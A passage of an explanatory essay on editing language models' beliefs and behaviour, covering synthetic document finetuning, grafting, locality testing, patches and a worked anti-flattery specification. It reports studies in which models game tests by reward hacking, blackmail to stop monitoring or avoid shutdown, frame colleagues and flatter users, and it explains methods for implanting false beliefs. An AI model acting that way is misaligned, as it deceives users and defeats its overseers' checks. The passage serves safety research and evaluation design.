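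Nutter and colleagues' own remedy is grafting. Developers make a chatbot in two stages: they first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. SDF normally starts from the finished chatbot. Grafting instead trains the base model on the documents, records the resulting weight change Δ, and adds it to the chatbot:

θ_chatbot + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_chatbot − θ_base)

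The right-hand side is the base model plus the change from the documents plus the change from the chatbot training. Grafting thus approximates a model that saw the documents before its chatbot training, without repeating that training. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. Figures are percentages or percentage points, except in the last row, which gives scores out of 100.

| Measure | Before SDF | Ordinary SDF | Grafting |
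|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the entities in the documents are real | 25 | 95 | 98 |
| Belief that the Tyrell Corporation is real | 3 | 53 | 18 |
| Belief that Harry Potter is real | 1 | 55 | 25 |
| Gap between real and made-up entities | 87 | 31 | 70 |
| How strongly the model shows the intended habit | 25 | 61 | 54 |

Grafting greatly reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it. Its main drawback was a weaker habit, slightly so in Qwen but much more in Llama 3.3 70B, where the score fell from 75 with ordinary SDF to 43. When researchers used grafting to implant five false facts in Qwen, it avoided 73% of the drift on made-up entities, though the model's belief in the facts was somewhat weaker (82 against 93). In a single training run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 284 billion parameters, it avoided only 37%. Grafting also requires the base model, which developers don't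 always release.

The small comparison of two Llama 3 models after SDF suggests a similar problem, since the 3-billion-parameter model also changed control beliefs. Each set of controls contained only 20 statements unconnected to the false fact, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath. Even in the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe separated plainly true statements from plainly false ones less well after SDF. The gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the false fact. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, while training on mathematics problems cut it to 0.75. So training on any unusual text, not just false documents, may have some of this effect.

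### Choosing the questions

These results suggest drawing locality questions from facts close to the edit in meaning, facts close to it in the network, and facts picked at random. The table applies this to the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome in 2025.

| Source | Example | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Near in meaning: same subject | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | Loss of other facts about the subject |
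| Near in meaning: same relation and old answer | In which city is the Louvre? | The new answer spreading to similar subjects |
| Near in meaning: an anchor | Which country is Rome in? | Loss of a fact that the consequences depend on |
| Near in the network | Whichever facts have the highest CLaRE scores | Changes that nobody would guess from the meaning |
| Random | What is the boiling point of water? | General damage |
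| Random: real, fictional and made-up names | Is the Tyrell Corporation a real company? | Reality drift |

Most of the questions close in meaning to the edit come from the specification's list of checked facts. A tester should ask each question twice, once by itself and once after a sentence stating the edit, and compare both answers with the original model's answers to the same prompts.

To find facts that are near the edited one in the network, the tester needs access to the original model's internal activity and a large collection of facts it has learned. Before the edit, the tester can rank these facts by their similarity to the one being edited. Someone then has to check the top of the list and remove any that should change under the specification, such as the tower's country. If the tester can't see inside the model, the only, though poor, substitute is a larger random sample.

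Testers can estimate how common damage is across everything the model knows by asking it random questions. If none of n random questions changes its answer, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 300 unchanged answers are consistent with damage to 1% of the model's beliefs. For an edit made by SDF, the tester should also train a copy of the model on the same amount of ordinary text and ask it the same questions, to separate the effects of the false fact from those of further training.

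In each group, the tester should use only questions that the original model answers consistently, and should record the edited model's actual answer, not just whether the old answer is still more likely than the new one. As with tests of how deeply a model holds an implanted belief, a result from one format may not hold in another. The tester should also keep each group's score separate, because ten failures among 50 questions about the tower and its neighbours, and none among 950 random questions, would combine into a locality score of 99%.

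## Specifying the scope of a change in behaviour

Sometimes a developer wants to change a model's behaviour rather than its beliefs. Suppose users complain that a coding assistant flatters them, for example by calling a function that crashes on an empty list "elegant" and "production-ready". The developer writes a behavioural patch, "Stop flattering users about their code", and has to decide how broadly it should apply.

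In the Eiffel Tower edit, facts such as Rome's country determine much of what else should change, and a model that ignores them contradicts itself. But a model patched to review code honestly can go on flattering bad poetry without contradiction. Whether the patch should also apply to poetry depends on why the developer wanted it, and no fact about the world settles that question.

### Why the scope depends on the reason

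Developers could give this instruction because users have released faulty software that the assistant praised, because professional programmers find the compliments a waste of time, or because the developers themselves consider false praise dishonest. The table shows where the labels "must change", "must stay" and "open" apply under each reason.

| What the model does now | Praise leads users to release faulty code | Praise wastes time | False praise is dishonest |
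|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a function that crashes "excellent" | Must change | Must change | Must change |
| Agrees, without praise, when a user wrongly insists that their code is secure | Must change | Open | Must change |
| Begins each code review with "Great question!" | Open | Must change | Open |
| Calls a dull short story "gripping" | Open | Open | Must change |
| Briefly and accurately tells a user that a function is well designed | Must stay | Open | Must stay |
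| Explains a bug patiently to a beginner | Must stay | Must stay | Must stay |

The reason for a patch serves the same purpose as the anchor in a factual edit, but the default needs more care. "Everything else stays as it is" is a sensible rule for facts because most of the model's factual beliefs were right before the edit, whereas behaviour outside the scope of a patch may be a fault that has not yet been fixed. If the patched model also stops flattering poets, a strict locality test would count the improvement as damage. "Open" therefore includes cases where the developer would accept either result.

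The instruction also specifies only what the model should stop doing. Like a deletion, it doesn't determine what the model does instead, which could be giving a neutral description, staying silent or insulting, so a specification has to state the replacement.

The specification also has to state what counts as flattery, since some code deserves praise. One test is to submit the same code twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model gives the user 8 out of 10 and the stranger 5, the difference is flattery. This test would miss a model that gives everybody 8, so the tester also needs code with known faults.

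### Writing the condition down

The most direct way to state a scope is to write a sentence with a condition in it. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that accepts corrections of the form "if c, then q" for classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews. A classifier may misread the slang in "The tacos were the bomb". The developer can then write "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", which should change how the model classifies the taco review but not how it classifies a report that the police found a bomb in a restaurant.

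The system separates the question of whether a patch applies from the question of what it changes. A gate, g(x, c), estimates the probability that condition c is true of input x. An interpreter, I(x, q), predicts the category from the input and the consequence q. The system then combines this prediction with the original model's, f(x):

Fix(x) = g(x, c) × I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] × f(x)

Suppose the original model gives the taco review a 30% chance of being positive, and the interpreter gives it 95%. If the gate puts the probability that the condition holds at 90%, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5%. For the report about a real bomb, a gate probability of 2% would leave the original prediction almost unchanged.

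The researchers trained the gate and interpreter on artificial examples with invented words such as "zubin" and "wug". The meaning of these words changed from one example to the next, so the model couldn't succeed without reading the patch.

They then tested patches such as "if food is good, then label is positive" on real reviews that praised the food and criticized the service, or the reverse. The patched model gave the required label 79.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the original. Where the condition was false, the patched model kept 99.4% of the original's predictions. In other tests, training needed as many as 100 labelled examples to match one to seven patches, and it sometimes introduced new errors.

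A condition for the flattery patch might be "If a user asks for an opinion on their code, give the opinion that you would give on a stranger's." An advantage of this sentence is that anyone can read it and object to it. But someone or something still has to decide whether a spreadsheet formula is code, or whether "Any thoughts?" is a request for an opinion. The sentence doesn't include a reason for the behaviour, so it doesn't help with unforeseen cases.

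### Leaving the boundary to a classifier

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, used examples to train a classifier to judge whether an input falls within an edit's scope. Their system, SERAC, leaves the original model unchanged and stores each edit in a separate memory. The classifier estimates the probability that an input is in the scope of each stored edit. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, a second model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

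The stored edit can describe a behaviour, as in "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative." On edits like this to a small chatbot, SERAC scored 0.991 out of 1 for success, while two earlier methods that learned to alter the weights scored about 0.5. SERAC caused no measurable change on other topics, but those topics came from anywhere in a large collection, so the result doesn't show whether a dislike of bananas would spread to plantains.

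Cases near the boundary were harder to classify. On a set of difficult factual questions, the classifier correctly classified 96.7% of the out-of-scope inputs that resembled an edit and 85.5% of the in-scope inputs that took some reasoning to connect with one. In a fact-checking task, it correctly classified only 70.6% of the difficult out-of-scope inputs. On the factual questions, the second model answered 98.7% of the difficult in-scope inputs correctly, so finding the boundary was harder than working out the new answer.

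Mitchell and colleagues point out that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, so they trained the classifier on labelled examples. But whoever labels the examples still has to decide the scope, and that decision is harder to inspect in a dataset than when it is written in a sentence.

Their sample outputs also show a side effect. After an edit towards a favourable view of vaccines, the chatbot claimed to have vaccinated its children since they were little. After the edit against bananas, it claimed to be allergic to them. The edits were meant to change only an attitude, but the model also made up facts to go with it. A model patched against flattery might similarly make up bugs so that its reviews sound critical.

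Both systems date from a time when most models followed instructions poorly. In one test, Murty and colleagues put a patch in front of the input to T5, a model with 770 million parameters, and the model changed 36% of the predictions that should have stayed the same. Chatbots have since become much better at following written conditions, so a developer can now put the flattery patch in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot reads before each conversation. The patch works only where the prompt is present, so developers also train the behaviour they want into the model's weights. Training has no gate, so it can affect the answer to any input, including those that SERAC would have passed to the original model.

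### Giving examples and limiting other change

To train the patch into the weights, a developer could collect samples of faulty code and pair each with an honest review. A second set of prompts would cover subjects on which the model should answer as before. If P is the original model and P′ the patched one, training can minimize:

Σ −log P′(y | x) over the in-scope examples + λ × Σ KL(P(· | x) ‖ P′(· | x)) over the out-of-scope prompts

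The first sum is small when the model gives the wanted review y. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in tests of locality, to penalize any change in the model's other answers. The number λ sets how much those changes count relative to the patch. Mitchell and colleagues used the same divergence to measure unwanted change after their edits to a chatbot's opinions.

The penalty protects only the answers to prompts in the second set and whatever happens to change with them, much as AlphaEdit protects only its stored facts. The developer may also protect some behaviour without noticing. For example, if the second set includes requests for opinions on short stories, training will preserve the model's flattery of authors. The second set should therefore exclude prompts whose answers are still open.

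Examples also leave the intended lesson unclear. A hundred honest reviews of bad code fit the rule "be honest about code", but they equally fit "be honest", "find fault with whatever users write" and "users are incompetent". Adding warm reviews of good code rules out "find fault with whatever users write". It does less to distinguish "be honest about code" from "be honest", because both rules lead to the same review of any piece of code.

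Training on examples can make a fix generalize widely in the intended way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods and data against ten common failures, a category in which they include sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents used scores on several safety benchmarks to improve each method. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized for, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Using several benchmarks probably helped, because together they define a failure more broadly than any one of them, and much more broadly than code reviews alone would.

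### When a narrow change spreads too far

Training can also change behaviour that nobody intended to change. The best-known case is an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes. They trained models on answers containing insecure code. The models learned to write such code, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This is called emergent misalignment; a model is "misaligned" when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

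The control experiments matter most for questions of scope. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code that the conversation framed as educational had this effect, even though the educational version still taught the model to produce vulnerable code. A plausible explanation is that the model learned what kind of assistant would give such an answer. An assistant that slips vulnerabilities into an unsuspecting user's program is malicious, but a helpful one could supply them for a lesson.

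Researchers later found the effect after other kinds of training. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, these include training on demonstrations of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and even on aesthetic preferences. Researchers have also found features inside models that correspond to misaligned characters and control the effect.

Honest code reviews fit a benign character, so there is less reason to expect this from the flattery patch. But if the developer takes the reviews from a forum whose members despise beginners, the examples will show contempt as well as honesty, and the model may learn both.

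### Changing the spread by changing the framing

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses framing to limit how far an unwanted behaviour spreads. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or excuses the behaviour, and removes the instruction afterwards. Because the instruction provides a reason for the behaviour in training, the model is less likely to behave that way elsewhere.

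For the reviews from the forum, the added instruction could be "This user has asked for a scathing tone." It should not also ask for an honest verdict, because then the model might learn to be honest only on request. *Shallow Beliefs* cites two studies that found the instruction's specificity can matter.

*Shallow Beliefs* tests the method. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. The researchers measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor's conversations with the model. The other two measured how often the model used blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for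 breaking financial rules.

Five training runs without any countermeasure produced reward hackers, with misalignment scores from 0.25 to 0.36. With inoculation prompting, where the training prompt described reward hacking as aligned behaviour, models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. The result may not hold everywhere, because another group reproduced the spread of misalignment from reward hacking but found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in its models.

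### Documents that changed what a model said

An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the training in which the unwanted behaviour appears. The main experiment in *Shallow Beliefs*, published in September 2026, tested whether training on documents could protect a model in advance. The researchers used SDF to train Llama 3.3 70B on 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. They then put the model through the same reinforcement learning.

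The documents led the model to describe reward hacking more favourably in direct answers and related tasks, even when a second model argued against this view. The model also judged its own hacked solutions more leniently. On tests adapted from those that Slocum and colleagues used for implanted facts, it appeared to have adopted the belief.

The documents did not prevent the misalignment. After reinforcement learning, the four runs that began with this model scored from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than any run without the documents. A separation this complete would occur by chance with probability 0.008, the smallest value that a test on so few runs can give. Nearly every run also learned to hack within 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps, sooner and more reliably than the runs without the documents.

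SDF alone made the model more willing to use blackmail against the monitoring system, so part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning. But the result was similar when the researchers left that scenario out. The reward hackers also scored higher than models trained on the same documents and then on problems with no way to cheat, so the documents alone cannot account for the whole score.

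The researchers also tested whether documents could create a link between reward hacking and a trait that the model did not already associate with it. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Reward hacking normally has little effect on how often the model gives consequentialist answers to moral questions. The model gave these answers much more often after training with both the documents and the reinforcement learning than after either one alone.

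The researchers conclude that SDF at this scale can add an association but does not easily override an existing one, such as the link models seem to have learned between reward hacking and bad character. They tested one model and one set of problems, and they acknowledge that the distinction is a simplification, because telling a model that hacking is helpful also adds an association.

A developer who wrote documents explaining that honest reviews are kinder than flattery would face the same uncertainty. The model might explain this convincingly when asked, but that would not show how it would behave after further training.

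### Reasons that carried over to distant tests

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Earlier research had found that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

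| Training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good conduct (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
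| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The examples in the second row of the table all showed the right action, but training on them had little effect. Training had a larger effect when the examples included explanations, which were in the answer a user would see, not in hidden reasoning.

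The advice examples were also much less like the test. In them, a user had the dilemma and the model only talked about it, whereas in the test the model had the dilemma itself and could act on it. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without a matching improvement in the broader assessment, which is harmful because it hides a problem that the test would otherwise reveal.

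Training on texts about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also reduced the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues also tried the reverse of inoculation, putting an instruction to be ruthless in front of examples of good conduct. This reduced misbehaviour by more, perhaps because the model learned to behave well despite the instruction.

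For the flattery patch, these results support using examples in which the model explains why a flattering review would harm the user. The developer could also include conversations in which users ask how to give a friend honest feedback. These would make the reason clearer, but they would also make the change more likely to spread to every kind of feedback, so they may be a poor choice for a developer who wants to change only how the model reviews code.

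### What could explain the difference

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey was less optimistic about training at the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but it comes from a team that investigates why Claude misbehaves.

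The results conflict less than they appear to. The later training in the reward-hacking study rewarded the conduct that caused the problem, while in *Teaching Claude Why* it rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced the documents' effect. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking where training encourages it. An explanation of why flattery is harmful might likewise have little effect if the developer then trained the model on ratings from users who enjoy flattery.

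The two studies also involved different kinds of change. The reward-hacking documents had to overcome a link between cheating and bad character, whereas ethical advice mostly extends what a chatbot has already learned about being helpful and honest. This difference fits the explanation in *Shallow Beliefs*, but not perfectly, because the stories about admirable AIs also had to overcome an existing association. Kutasov and colleagues think that models learn from science fiction to expect AIs to misbehave. The stories still reduced misbehaviour but did not eliminate it.

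The content of the text may matter more than the amount, since 3 million tokens of advice succeeded where 200 million tokens of documents failed. The documents gave the model an opinion about reward hacking, while the advice showed it weighing reasons and reaching a decision.

Another possible cause is when the training took place. The reward-hacking study applied SDF to a finished chatbot, whereas Kutasov and colleagues applied it to a base model and trained it for conversation afterwards. Nutter and colleagues found that SDF on a finished chatbot weakens both its preferences and its grasp of what is real. They asked models to choose between pairs of items and scored how decisive the choices were from 0 to 100. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 84.8 to 41.6 after SDF to install a habit, but only to 73.3 with grafting, which trains the base model and transfers the change.

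Nutter and colleagues warn that this kind of damage can be mistaken for a real spread of behaviour. If a model trained to lie about one subject starts to lie about others, it may have learned to be dishonest, or the training may just have made it less coherent. Repeating the reward-hacking study with a base model would show whether this problem affects its results.

Lindsey's judgement and the results of *Teaching Claude Why* may also rest on different ideas of what counts as a distant test. Giving advice about dilemmas is very different in format from acting in them, but both are about ethics. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some effects of training were narrow. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and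 what "you" think. The training seems to have shaped a character that the model doesn't always take itself to be playing.

No experiment has separated these explanations, so a developer can't yet predict how far a patch will spread from the type of training alone.

### A specification for the flattery patch

The specification below is for the developer whose users release faulty software because the assistant praised it.

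| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Stop flattering users about their code. |
| Reason | Users rely on the praise and release software that doesn't work. |
| Condition | A user asks for an assessment of code, including scripts and spreadsheet formulas, or asks whether it is ready to use. |
| Replacement | Give the verdict that the same code would get if a stranger had written it, and mention the most serious fault first. |
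| Must change | Praise for faulty code. Agreement with a user who wrongly insists that the code works. |
| Must stay | Accurate praise. A polite tone. Patience with beginners. The model doesn't report bugs that aren't there. |
| Open | Feedback on stories, essays and business plans. It may become more honest, but not ruder. |
| Limits on training data | Explain why each verdict helps the user. Leave out contemptuous reviews, or add a training prompt that accounts for their tone. Don't use open cases to penalize change. |
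| Later training | Repeat all the tests after any further training, especially training on users' ratings. |

The tests should measure rates, since a model may flatter one user and not the next. A tester could submit 200 faulty programs, each once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts before and after the patch. The tester could also submit 200 sound programs to check whether the model had begun to invent faults. Some tests should give the model a task instead of a question, such as deciding whether to release a user's program, because a model might write a frank review and then release the faulty program anyway.
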